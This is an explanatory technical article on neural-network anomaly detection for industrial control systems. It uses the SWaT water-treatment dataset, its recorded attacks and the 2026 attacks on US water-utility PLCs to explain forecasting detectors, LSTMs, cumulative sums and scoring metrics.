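# Neural-network anomaly detectors for industrial control systems

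## Plant data, the SWaT testbed and how a detector works

A neural-network anomaly detector for an industrial control system learns from a plant's stored readings how they normally vary together, and raises an alarm when new readings depart from that pattern. A cyberattack, a failing sensor or an operator's mistake can cause the departure. Research on these detectors has grown quickly since about 2017, soon after a laboratory in Singapore released eleven days of data from a small working water-treatment plant. The networks differ considerably in design, but most learn from the same kind of data and produce alarms in the same way.

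### Industrial control systems

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment or power generation. NIST, the US standards institute, classes it as a form of operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that monitors or changes the physical world. Sensors measure quantities such as the level in a tank, the flow in a pipe or the pressure at a membrane, and actuators, usually pumps or valves, change the process.

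The programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer, sits between the sensors and the actuators. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) describes a fixed cycle in which the PLC reads the latest sensor values, runs its control program and sends the resulting signals to the actuators. Each cycle takes a few milliseconds, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021). The actuators alter the process, the sensors register the change, and the next cycle starts from the new values.

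A PLC might keep a tank topped up by opening an inlet valve when the level sensor reads low and closing it when the sensor reads high. The PLC's only information about the water is the reading it receives. If an intruder replaces that reading in transit, the PLC overfills the tank or lets it empty, even though it is following its program correctly.

Operators watch the process on a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows a diagram of the plant with current values and alarms and lets them send commands by hand. A supervisory workstation, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers data from all the PLCs and can override them. A server called the historian stores the readings over time. Engineers use these records to analyse past operation, and the detector is trained on them.

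A neural network can learn those data because control is repetitive. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* that a given setting of the pumps and valves produces much the same change in the sensor readings each time it recurs.

### The SWaT testbed and dataset

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down but working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The university's cyber-security centre, iTrust, built it, and it has run since March 2015, treating about 19 litres of water a minute. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes six stages. Stage 1 draws raw water into a tank, and stage 2 disinfects it and adjusts its acidity. In stage 3, an ultrafiltration membrane removes particles larger than 0.1 micrometres. In stage 4, ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine, which would damage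 the finer membranes of stage 5. Stage 5 uses reverse osmosis to separate purified water from a reject stream. Stage 6 stores both and uses the reject water to flush the ultrafiltration membrane. Each stage has its own PLC.

Every device has a tag. According to *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019), the letters give the type of device, the first digit gives the stage, and the remaining digits give the device's number. For example, LIT101 is a level sensor in stage 1, and P101 and MV101 are a pump and a motorised valve in the same stage.

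The historian logged 51 variables once a second, 25 from sensors and 26 from actuators. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the dataset, mistakenly lists the level sensor LIT401 as an actuator in its table of variables. This error probably explains why some later work, such as *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), counts 24 sensors. Eight of the 26 actuators are backup pumps, and one more pump did not yet exist when the recording began, so some columns hardly vary.

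The recording ran from 22 December 2015 to 2 January 2016, according to the timestamps in *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020). *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) counts 496,800 records in the normal file and 449,919 in the attack file. At one record per second, these cover 5.75 and 5.2 days, though the dataset is usually described as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks.

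Papers also give different sizes for the normal file, but the differences are harmless and come from leaving out data at the start of the recording. According to the iTrust dataset page, a second version omits the first 30 minutes, when the plant was emptying a storage tank, and has 495,000 records. Other researchers cut more. Kravchik and Shabtai, for example, dropped the first 16,000 records because the plant started with empty tanks and took five to six hours to fill them.

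The research team launched 41 attacks by intercepting data packets on the network that links the PLCs to the SCADA workstation and changing the values inside. Inoue and colleagues note that five of the attacks (numbers 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18) had no effect on the physical process, so most papers refer to 36 attacks but keep the original numbering, which runs to 41. Of the 36, 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator in a single stage, and the other ten involved several points or several stages.

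The attackers seldom hid their actions. When a false command switched a pump, the log showed the pump switching. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) point out this limitation in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*. Detection rates on SWaT are therefore little evidence of how well a detector would catch an intruder who also falsifies the data the historian stores.

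Goh and colleagues labelled the records by hand from a log of each attack's start and end. The attack file has 54,621 records labelled "attack" and 395,298 labelled "normal", so attack records make up 12.14 per cent of the file, the share that *DKD-KAN* (2026) reports. One of the 36 attacks accounts for about two-thirds of the attack records. Kravchik and Shabtai report that it lasted 35,899 seconds, nearly ten hours, while the second longest lasted 1,689 seconds and the shortest 100 seconds.

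### Attack 30

In normal operation, the water level in the first tank follows a repeating cycle. Lin and colleagues fitted a model to the LIT101 readings and found that the level rises slowly and then quickly, stays constant for a while once the tank is full, falls quickly, and starts to rise again.

In attack 30, the attackers tried to run this tank dry. They replaced the LIT101 reading with a constant 700 mm and kept pump P101, which carries water out of the tank, running for 20 minutes. As the real level sank, the PLC still received 700 mm, not the low reading that would have made it stop the pump. According to the attack table in Inoue and colleagues, the attackers also held the inlet valve MV101 open, and the backup pump P102 started on its own because the tank in stage 3 was running low. With the valve open, the level could fall only because the pumps took water out faster than it came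 in.

The pump is at risk because running without water can damage it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a similar attack on the same tank, in which the attackers froze the level reading at 790 mm. Once the real level had dropped to 150 mm, the tank could no longer supply the next stage, the outflow weakened and the pump became noisy. When the attackers stopped, the logged level fell abruptly because the PLC was receiving the true measurement again.

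A low-level alarm on LIT101 would not have gone off during attack 30, because it would have read the same false 700 mm. That level is normal for this tank, and P101 runs in every normal cycle, but it is unusual for the level to stand still below the top of its range for 20 minutes while a pump draws water from the tank. In attack 21, the attackers had the opposite aim, to overflow the tank. They used the same false value and kept the inlet valve open for 12 minutes. To tell either attack from normal running, a detector has to relate the level to the pumps, the valve and the recent past.

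After attack 30 ended, the plant took a long time to return to its usual cycle. The records from that recovery are labeled "normal" even though the plant was still disturbed, which is one source of the disputes over scoring.

### WADI, BATADAL and HAI

WADI (Water Distribution) is a second iTrust testbed, in which large tanks supply a set of smaller consumer tanks. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 14 days of normal operation, two days with 15 attacks in total, and 123 sensors and actuators, but Kravchik and Shabtai count 126 features and 16 attacks. In 2019 iTrust removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable, so results on the older and newer files are not strictly comparable.

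BATADAL, short for Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, is a dataset that the organisers of a detection contest produced by simulating a fictional town's water network. It has 43 variables and only one record per hour. The training data covers a year of normal operation, and the test data contains seven attacks. The attackers concealed themselves by replaying earlier readings to the supervisory computer.

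The HAI dataset comes from a South Korean testbed that connects a physical boiler, turbine and water-treatment unit to a simulator of power generation. It extends testing beyond water plants, and Conti and colleagues list it among the datasets that contain physical measurements.

### From plant records to an alarm

The detectors share a recipe of four steps.

1. Fit a model to records of normal operation.
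2. Compare each new record with what the model expects. The difference, variable by variable, is the residual.
3. Combine the residuals into a single score for that moment.
4. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The first step is normal-only training, which uses no examples of attacks. Papers call this "unsupervised" or "semi-supervised", sometimes both in the same text. It is useful because recorded attacks are scarce and a new attack may not resemble an old one. But Kravchik and Shabtai state that it requires the training data to contain every state of the plant, and every transition between states, that will occur later. A harmless state that is missing from the training data can look as abnormal as an attack.

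Their 2018 paper gives a typical version of the remaining steps. Let y be the recorded value of a variable and ŷ the value the model expects. The size of the residual is

e = |y − ŷ|.

Some variables are harder to predict than others, so a raw error of a given size means more for one sensor than for another. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore compare each error with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that variable's errors:

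z = |e − μ| / σ.

The detector's score is the largest z among all the variables. The detector raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold T for a minimum time W, so the brief spikes that occur whenever a pump switches on or off don't trigger alarms. The tested thresholds ranged from 1.8 to 3.0, and the durations from 50 to 300 seconds.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model's error on LIT101 averages 2 mm in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. At some second, the model predicts 694 mm and the logged value is 700 mm, so the error is 6 mm and z is (6 − 2) / 1 = 4. If no other variable has a larger z, the score is 4, which exceeds a threshold of 3. If the score stays above the threshold for the required time, the operator gets an alarm.

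The network of Inoue and colleagues instead outputs a probability for each actuator state and sensor value. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so improbable records score higher. Many small deviations can therefore add up to a high score, which would not happen if the score were a maximum, because a maximum depends only on the variable that deviates most.

A detector trained only on normal data still needs a threshold. Both of these groups chose the setting that gave the best detection result, which can only be measured with labelled attacks. A plant with no recorded attacks cannot choose its threshold this way.

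Detectors fall into two families, depending on how the model produces its expected readings. A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from recent ones and scores the prediction error. In one set-up, Kravchik and Shabtai gave the network 200 seconds of data and had it predict second 201. A reconstruction detector takes the readings it is to judge, compresses them through a narrow middle layer, reconstructs them, and scores the reconstruction error. The narrow layer cannot hold every possible combination of readings, so training makes the network good at reconstructing the combinations that occur in normal operation and, ideally, poor at reconstructing others.

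Attack 30 is hard to detect with a forecaster that predicts only one second ahead. Once the level reading freezes at 700 mm, the model's recent inputs for that level are frozen too. A tank loses very little water in one second, so even a model that has learned the effect of the pump will predict a value close to 700 mm, and the residual may stay small for most of the 20 minutes. The jumps at the start and end, where the reading switches between true and false values, should be easier to detect. A reconstruction detector that takes in a longer stretch of data can in principle detect that the pump ran while the level stayed the same, but it may reconstruct the flat line accurately and miss the attack.

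### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Four measures recur in the results. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 records, 120 belong to attacks, about the same share as in SWaT. A detector raises an alarm on 100 records, and 80 of those alarms are correct.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80 / 100 = 0.80. Recall is the share of attack records that the detector found: 80 / 120 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

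F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a detector cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant cases. One that raised an alarm on every record of SWaT's attack file would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.12, for an F1 of about 0.22. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide. In the imagined log a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 88 per cent of the time.

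The same formulas apply if the unit is a whole attack instead of a single record, but they can give very different scores. Attack 30 lasts about 1,200 seconds. A detector that raises an alarm for 300 of them has a record-level recall of 0.25 on that attack, while attack-level scoring counts the attack as found. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit the researchers counted.

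Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not, because it covers every threshold. The curve plots the share of attack records flagged against the share of normal records wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. In the example, the detector flags 0.67 of the attack records and 20 / 880 = 0.023 of the normal ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, so it is 1 if every attack record scores higher than every normal one and 0.5 if the scores are random. Kravchik and Shabtai computed it from single records only, because the curve needs a count of negative cases and there is no sensible way to count attacks that did not happen.

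## Why neural networks replaced hand-built and linear models

An attacker can enter an industrial control system through the operator's screen, the engineering workstation, the network, a PLC or a sensor. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, argue that whatever the route, the aim is most often to change the physical process, such as by overflowing a tank or interrupting the water supply, so they look for the attack's effect on that process. For example, opening a valve should raise the water level. If the level doesn't change or rises too fast, someone may have falsified the reading, or the sensor may be faulty.

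The alternative is to search network traffic for signs of known attacks, as companies do on office networks. Kravchik and Shabtai consider this ineffective for industrial plants because so few attacks on them are on record. An intruder may also use the same software as the plant's engineers, which seems to have happened in 2026.

### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

Since at least March 2026, hackers have disrupted PLCs at American water, energy and local government organisations. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other agencies, describes how they found PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet, connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software, and copied the project files, which contain the control program. They then altered or deleted parts of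 the program and falsified the data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without alerting operators. At one site the hackers kept the control logic for downstream equipment but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits.

The agencies compared this campaign to one begun in November 2023 by CyberAv3ngers, which is affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, attributes a sustained campaign in the US and the UK to the same group. It traces a shift from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group could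 rewrite control logic and change the values that operators see without custom malware. It probably connected through standard engineering software, so its traffic could pass for authorised work. The earlier campaign also went beyond defacement, since the FBI reports that its hackers replaced control programs.

Another wave of attacks began on 27 July 2026. Within days, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. The attackers changed the PLCs' network addresses and set passwords on them, which locked operators out. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual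 operation. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports, citing state officials, that over 30 systems were targeted in Minnesota. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives the national figure and calls the attribution uncertain, and the FBI's notice on this wave doesn't name a culprit.

A detector that watches the process could help against some of these attacks. If an intruder rewrites a PLC's program so that a pump keeps running below its usual cut-off level, the pump and the level no longer follow their normal pattern. A detector on a separate computer can then raise an alarm even if the intruder has disabled the PLC's own. It can also do so when the operator's screen shows false values, as long as the historian still receives true ones. A detector would have added little in the July attacks, where the first sign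 of trouble was that the PLC had stopped responding. The agencies' main advice was to take PLCs off the public internet, which removes the access that both sets of attackers relied on.

### A water balance for one tank

To notice that a reading is wrong, a detector needs some idea of what the reading should be. For a single tank with straight sides, arithmetic is enough:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) / area.

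In an illustrative example, water enters a tank with a floor area of 1.5 square metres at 2.5 cubic metres an hour, and the outlet is shut. The level should rise by 2.5 / 3,600 / 1.5 = 0.00046 metres, or about 0.46 mm, a second. A level reading that climbs by 1 mm a second is suspect. Either more water is coming in than the flow meter records, or one of the two instruments is wrong, and the calculation cannot show which. Since single readings are noisy, an engineer would compare them over a longer period. In a minute the level should rise by 28 mm, and a rise of 60 mm is hard to put down to noise.

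The same balance would also expose attacks like attack 30, in which the attackers froze the level reading at 700 mm while water drained from the tank. If the inlet valve stays open while a pump removes 3 cubic metres an hour, the tank loses half a cubic metre an hour and its level falls by 0.09 mm a second. That drop is too small to notice from one second to the next, but it adds up to 111 mm over 20 minutes, so a level reading that stays constant for that long is inconsistent with the flow meter readings.

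A whole plant is much harder to describe in this way. One reason is that PLCs switch equipment on and off at set levels. If the PLC opens the inlet valve at 500 mm and closes it at 800 mm, then in normal operation a reading of 650 mm can be followed by a higher or a lower one, depending on which limit the water reached last.

Flows may also change with the level. When a tank drains by gravity, the outflow is proportional to the square root of the height of water above the outlet. An outlet that passes 2 cubic metres an hour under 1 metre of water passes 1 cubic metre an hour under 25 centimetres. A straight line that fits the curve closely around 1 metre would predict 1.25 cubic metres an hour at the lower level, 25 per cent too much. A pump's flow is steadier, but it can also vary with pressure.

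Delays also complicate modelling. In SWaT, water from the first tank passes through chemical dosing before it reaches the ultrafiltration stage, so the readings there depend on what an upstream pump was doing some time earlier. The data also mix continuous and binary variables. A level can take any value in a range, but a pump is either on or off, so a prediction that it is 0.6 on does not match any state of the plant. Inoue and colleagues note that even defining a prediction error is difficult for such a mixture.

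### Physical invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds whenever the plant is working properly. The water balance is one. A simpler one is that the level in the first tank must rise while the inlet valve is open and the outlet pumps are off. Several groups derived invariants for SWaT from the physics of its stages and checked live readings against them.

Hand-built rules need no training data, an operator can follow the reasoning behind an alarm, and a broken rule narrows the search to the few devices it covers. Kravchik and Shabtai describe research on electricity grids that identified a misbehaving controller by checking for violations of the conservation of power against neighbouring parts of the grid.

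One objection to hand-built rules is that they are specific to one system. A power grid's invariants are simple and well known, but a water treatment plant has many more kinds of equipment, and an engineer must work out its rules and revise them when the plant changes. The 51 variables in SWaT, a water treatment testbed, form 1,275 pairs. Most pairs have no useful relation, but someone has to decide which ones do, and some relations involve three or more variables.

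Software can also learn readable rules from data. A method by Jones and colleagues describes normal behaviour with a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the level stays below 800 mm until the valve closes". Inoue and colleagues doubt that it would suit SWaT, because a plant with so many variables and such irregular dynamics is unlikely to have a short description.

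The BATADAL contest is good evidence for building a model by hand. Of the seven competing teams, the one with the best results had modelled the water network precisely in MATLAB. Kravchik and Shabtai reply that a precise model is difficult to make and has to be rebuilt for each plant. The contest also favoured this approach because its data came from a simulation, so equations that reproduced the plant almost exactly were certain to exist. That is not certain for a real plant, where pipes leak and pumps wear out.

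### State-space models

Control engineers have a general way to write down how a system responds to commands. A linear state-space model consists of two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + ε(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k) + e(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the system at step k, u(k) is the set of commands to the actuators, and y(k) is the set of sensor measurements. Random disturbances in the process are written ε(k), and sensor noise is e(k). A, B, C and D are constant matrices that engineers can estimate from recorded data. The first equation gives the next state, and the second gives the measurements expected in a given state. A detector compares these expected measurements with the ones it receives.

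For the tank in the example, x is the level in millimetres and u has two entries, one for the valve and one for the pump, each 1 for on and 0 for off. A is 1 because the level doesn't change on its own. B is (0.463, −0.556), the change in level per second from the open valve and from the running pump. C is 1 and D is 0 because the sensor reads the level directly. With both devices on, the model predicts a fall of 0.093 mm a second, as before.

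A linear model can handle many variables together, and it can represent a delay if its state includes earlier values. But each device always has the same effect in the model, so it cannot reproduce a flow that varies with the square root of the tank level, except near one chosen level.

Kravchik and Shabtai name two other limits. The first equation requires the controller's commands, which most public datasets do not include, and many attacks alter the PLC's logic without violating the process dynamics.

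The second limit matters for the 2026 attacks. A state-space model takes the commands as given and predicts how the water will respond. If a PLC with a rewritten program keeps a pump running as its tank empties, the level falls as the equations predict and the residual stays near zero. A detector needs a model of the controller as well as the water to recognise the command as abnormal. Historian records cover both, so a model fitted to them can learn the levels at which the pump normally stops.

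### Autoregressive models and PASAD

An autoregressive model predicts a variable from its own recent values:

y(t) = c + a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + … + aₚ y(t−p) + ε(t).

The coefficients a₁ to aₚ are constants fitted to past data, c is another constant, and ε(t) is noise. The model takes little compute to fit and run, and needs no information about the plant. For a tank that fills at a steady rate, the rule y(t) = 2y(t−1) − y(t−2) is exact. After readings of 600.00 and 600.46 mm, it predicts 600.92 mm.

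The rule fails as soon as the valve closes, because it does not include the valve. It would also be of little use against attack 30, because it would keep predicting the frozen value. Kravchik and Shabtai say more generally that autoregressive models have limitations when the variables depend on one another. A version with several variables can address this by including the valve and the pump, but it is still linear. Inoue and colleagues consider linear models unsuitable for SWaT, where nonlinear physical processes interact with digital control logic.

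PASAD, a more recent method, also works on one series at a time but compares longer stretches of it. It cuts the signal into overlapping pieces and uses singular value decomposition, a matrix calculation, to separate the strongest recurring patterns from the noise. It treats new pieces that depart from those patterns as anomalous. The method needs only one sensor's history and can detect a change in a signal's shape even when each value is normal. According to Kravchik and Shabtai, however, it cannot detect a change in the correlation between variables. For example, if an attacker replays the previous day's genuine filling cycle while the tank is draining, the level signal has its usual shape, and the attack shows up as a mismatch between that signal and the pump's activity.

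### TABOR and the one-class SVM

TABOR, which Qin Lin and colleagues published in 2018, learns two kinds of graphical model from SWaT's normal records. The first is a timed automaton, a diagram of states with limits on how long each may last. For a tank level, the states are segments of the signal, such as a slow rise, a flat stretch or a quick fall. The second is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability for each combination. It relates the segments to the states of the pumps and valves. TABOR can raise an alarm because a segment lasted too long, came in the wrong order or did not fit what the pumps and valves were doing.

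An operator can read these diagrams and see where the plant has departed from its normal pattern. However, the diagrams lose some detail, because two slow rises at slightly different rates may end up as the same segment. TABOR's F1 score on SWaT was slightly higher than that of Inoue and colleagues' network, so accuracy does not explain why later researchers preferred neural networks.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around normal examples and classifies anything outside it as abnormal. Inoue and colleagues trained theirs on short windows of consecutive records, so that each example included some of the recent past. With 51 variables, a window of ten records is a point with 510 coordinates. Their kernel, a measure of similarity between points, lets the boundary curve, so the method avoids the linear models' main weakness. On SWaT, it performed almost as well as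 their neural network.

The SVM was very sensitive to data preparation, though. It did well only after the attack file was rescaled by its own mean and variance, which a live detector would not have because they depend on readings that have yet to arrive.

### Classifiers trained on attacks

All the learned models described so far train only on normal records. A supervised classifier trains on both normal and attack records and learns to tell them apart. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that such classifiers have reached high precision, but say they are limited to the attacks in the training data. One trained on attack 30 might learn that a level frozen at 700 mm is a sign of an attack, and miss the similar attack that froze it at 790 mm.

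A plant that has never been attacked has no examples of attacks for training a classifier, and its operators can hardly stage dangerous ones on working equipment. Inoue and colleagues describe a proposal to generate examples by inserting random faults into the control code and recording the resulting behaviour. This requires access to the code, and the research was still preliminary when they wrote in 2017. The classifier would also learn the kinds of fault the researchers thought to insert, which may differ from what an attacker would do.

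### The case for neural networks

Inoue and colleagues argue that an accurate model of a plant is notoriously hard to build because its control algorithms and physical processes are so closely bound together. A neural network can learn nonlinear relations without prior knowledge of the system, from logs that the historian already keeps. Two years later, Kravchik and Shabtai similarly argue that building models by hand takes a long time, requires a deep understanding of the plant, and does not scale. They describe their own method as generic and free of manual configuration.

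A network gets this flexibility from simple parts. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum s unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose q is the flow that a pipe could deliver, always below 10 cubic metres an hour, and v is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut. A single unit can compute

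max(0, q + 10v − 10).

When the valve is open, the sum equals q. When it is shut, the sum is q − 10, which is negative, so the unit outputs zero. The unit thus combines a continuous variable with a discrete one to give the actual inflow. A linear model cannot do this because it can only add a fixed amount for an open valve. Several such units together can approximate a curve like the square root with short straight lines. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the normal records, so nobody has to choose them.

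A network that receives only the current readings cannot distinguish a rising tank level from a falling one unless the valve reading shows which it is. Designers therefore supply a series of past readings or use a network with internal memory, and their designs differ mainly in how they do this.

Neural networks remove the need for engineers to write equations describing the plant, but preparing the data may still take engineering knowledge. Kravchik and Shabtai kept one record for every five seconds of SWaT data and one for every ten seconds of WADI data, and removed twelve unstable variables from WADI. Someone setting up a detector at a new plant would face similar choices. They also found that principal component analysis, a linear technique, could detect attacks well after suitable data preparation, which weakens the case against linear methods as a class.

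Neural networks lack some advantages of the older methods. Their weights have no physical meaning that an engineer could check against a drawing of the plant. They also have no guarantee outside the range of their training data comparable to that of an invariant such as the water balance, which holds at any level and flow, including those that have never occurred.

### What the approach assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the training data cover everything the plant normally does, which is difficult for SWaT. Excluding backup pumps, the plant has 17 actuators. Even with only two positions each, they would have 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible combinations. The control program rules out most of these, but a week of records may still omit some that it allows. A likely omission is a backup pump starting when the main pump fails. The designers intended this, but a network trained on few or no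 such starts may treat one as an attack.

The plant must also keep behaving as it did during training. According to Kravchik and Shabtai, autoregressive models and recurrent neural networks have a stricter requirement, that the data be stationary (their probability distribution stays the same over time) or can be made stationary by a transformation. Switching to a neural network does not remove this problem. Several SWaT variables have different distributions in the normal and attack files.

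The training data should be free of attacks and faults, or the network may learn them as normal. Engineers would have trouble confirming that the data is clean if the plant has run for years with a miscalibrated sensor or an undetected intruder.

Finally, a detector can only detect an attack that leaves some trace in the readings it receives. Kravchik and Shabtai assume an attacker who can falsify sensor values on their way to the PLC, so that the PLC and the detector receive the same false data. Erba and colleagues assume an attacker who can also send the detector a separate stream of invented readings. Kravchik and Shabtai consider their own assumption more realistic, but the 2026 campaigns make that less certain. An intruder who can rewrite a PLC's program may be able to change the values it passes on, and if the historian takes its data from that PLC, the detector will receive readings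 that the intruder chose.

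## Recurrent networks that forecast the plant's next state

Several of the first neural detectors tested on SWaT were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes the plant's records in order and carries information forward from one second to the next, so its forecast can depend on what the pumps and valves did earlier. Most of these detectors predict the next record and compute an anomaly score from the prediction error. They use the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

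### How an LSTM keeps a memory

A simple recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at every step using the latest readings. In principle this list can hold any useful fact about the past, but such networks are hard to train. Training works backwards from a forecast error to find how much each earlier step contributed, and every step multiplies the training signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.2 per cent of the signal is left after 60 steps, so the network can hardly learn that an event a minute ago mattered. If the factor is above 1, the signal grows exponentially. Kravchik and Shabtai used LSTMs because these networks reduce this problem.

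An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and three gates that control it. Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Ti-iLSTM*, give the equations in their usual form:

f(t) = σ(W_f [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_f)

i(t) = σ(W_i [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_i)

o(t) = σ(W_o [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_o)

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ tanh(W_c [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_c)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

Here x(t) is the latest record and h(t−1) is the previous hidden state. The network learns the weights W and the constants b during training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

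The forget gate f sets how much of each old cell value is kept, and the input gate i sets how much new information enters. The output gate o sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, from which a final layer computes the forecast. With one-second steps, 55 per cent of a stored value remains after a minute if the forget gate stays at 0.99, and 94 per cent if it stays at 0.999. The training signal that travels back through the cell state fades at the same rate.

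This memory solves the problem of the tank that starts to fill at 500 mm and stops at 800 mm, where a reading of 650 mm can precede a rise or a fall. An LSTM could set one cell value to 1 when the level reaches 500 mm and to −1 when it reaches 800 mm, and keep the value unchanged in between. At 650 mm, it would forecast a rise if the value is 1 and a fall if it is −1. The network also needs memory because of the delays between stages. Joshi and colleagues chose an LSTM for this reason, pointing out that a mismatch between a command and its effect often becomes visible only over several consecutive records.

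### Cumulative sums on the first stage

Members of the team that recorded the SWaT data were among the first to forecast a plant's next state with a recurrent network. In *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) applied stacked LSTM layers, each reading the output of the one below, to SWaT's first stage, which has only five variables. To decide when to raise an alarm, they added up the forecast errors over time instead of judging each error alone, a method from factory quality control called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

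Let r(t) be the recorded value minus the forecast. In its standard form, the method keeps two sums for each variable, one for errors above zero and one for errors below:

H(0) = L(0) = 0

H(t) = max(0, H(t−1) + r(t) − k)

L(t) = min(0, L(t−1) + r(t) + k)

The constant k is a small allowance for ordinary error. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls it the reference value. The detector raises an alarm when H rises above an upper limit or L falls below a lower one. Goh and colleagues set both limits by experiment, separately for each variable.

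Cumulative sums suit attacks like attack 30, in which the level reading stayed at 700 mm while the tank drained. If an LSTM has learned to forecast a fall of 0.09 mm a second whenever the pump outpaces the inlet valve, each frozen reading is 0.09 mm higher than the forecast, an error far too small to justify an alarm. With k = 0.04 mm, however, the sum H grows by 0.05 mm a second and passes a limit of 10 mm after 200 seconds, well before the attack ends. The method works only if the network forecasts the fall, because a network that repeated the last reading would have no error to add up.

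The detector found nine of the ten attacks on the first stage and raised four false alarms. Counted by attack, that gives a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.78. This is a good result for such an early attempt, but it covers only a small part of the plant.

Later researchers had less success with cumulative sums. Kravchik and Shabtai tried them with their own networks and got better results from the threshold-and-duration rule. They also disliked having to choose two limits for every variable, which would mean 102 settings for all of SWaT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, applied the sums to nine SWaT variables one at a time. The record-level F1 ranged from 0.08 for a chemical sensor to 0.52 for a tank level, and for one flow meter the method flagged every record. They mention no forecasting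 network, so their poor scores are probably weak evidence about Goh and colleagues' combination of forecasting and cumulative sums.

### A probability for every device

Inoue and colleagues extended the approach to all six stages and all 36 attacks. They also changed the network to output probabilities, so that less probable records get higher anomaly scores. In a detector that scores records by forecast error, a 6 mm error counts the same whether the level was steady or changing abruptly. They blame this for the low recall, about 10 per cent, of an earlier LSTM detector that applied one threshold to all its errors.

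A single distribution over whole records would be unmanageable. SWaT's 26 actuators have about 67 million combinations even with only two positions each, and the sensors can take any value in a range. The network instead handles one device at a time. Let a₁ to aₙ be the actuator positions in the current record and s₁ to sₘ the sensor values. The score is

−Σⱼ log qⱼ(aⱼ | past, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁) − Σₖ log rₖ(sₖ | past, a₁, …, aₙ, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁).

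The bar means "given". An LSTM summarises the past, and the network uses its output to compute q₁, the probability of each position of the first actuator. The network then takes the position the historian recorded as input and computes the probabilities for the second actuator, and so on through the list. For each sensor, it outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution rₖ. This order lets the network use a pump's recorded state when it forecasts the level in the same second.

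In an invented example with one pump and one level sensor, the network gives a probability of 0.95 that the pump is on. It expects a level of 694 mm if the pump is on and 695 mm if it is off, with a standard deviation of 2 mm in both cases. The pump adds −ln q to the score, where q is the probability the network gave to the pump's actual state. The level adds ½ ln(2πσ²) + (s − μ)² / 2σ², where s is the measured level, μ the expected level and σ the standard deviation.

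| Pump | Level | Pump's contribution | Level's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 695 mm | 0.05 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| On | 700 mm | 0.05 | 6.11 | 6.16 |
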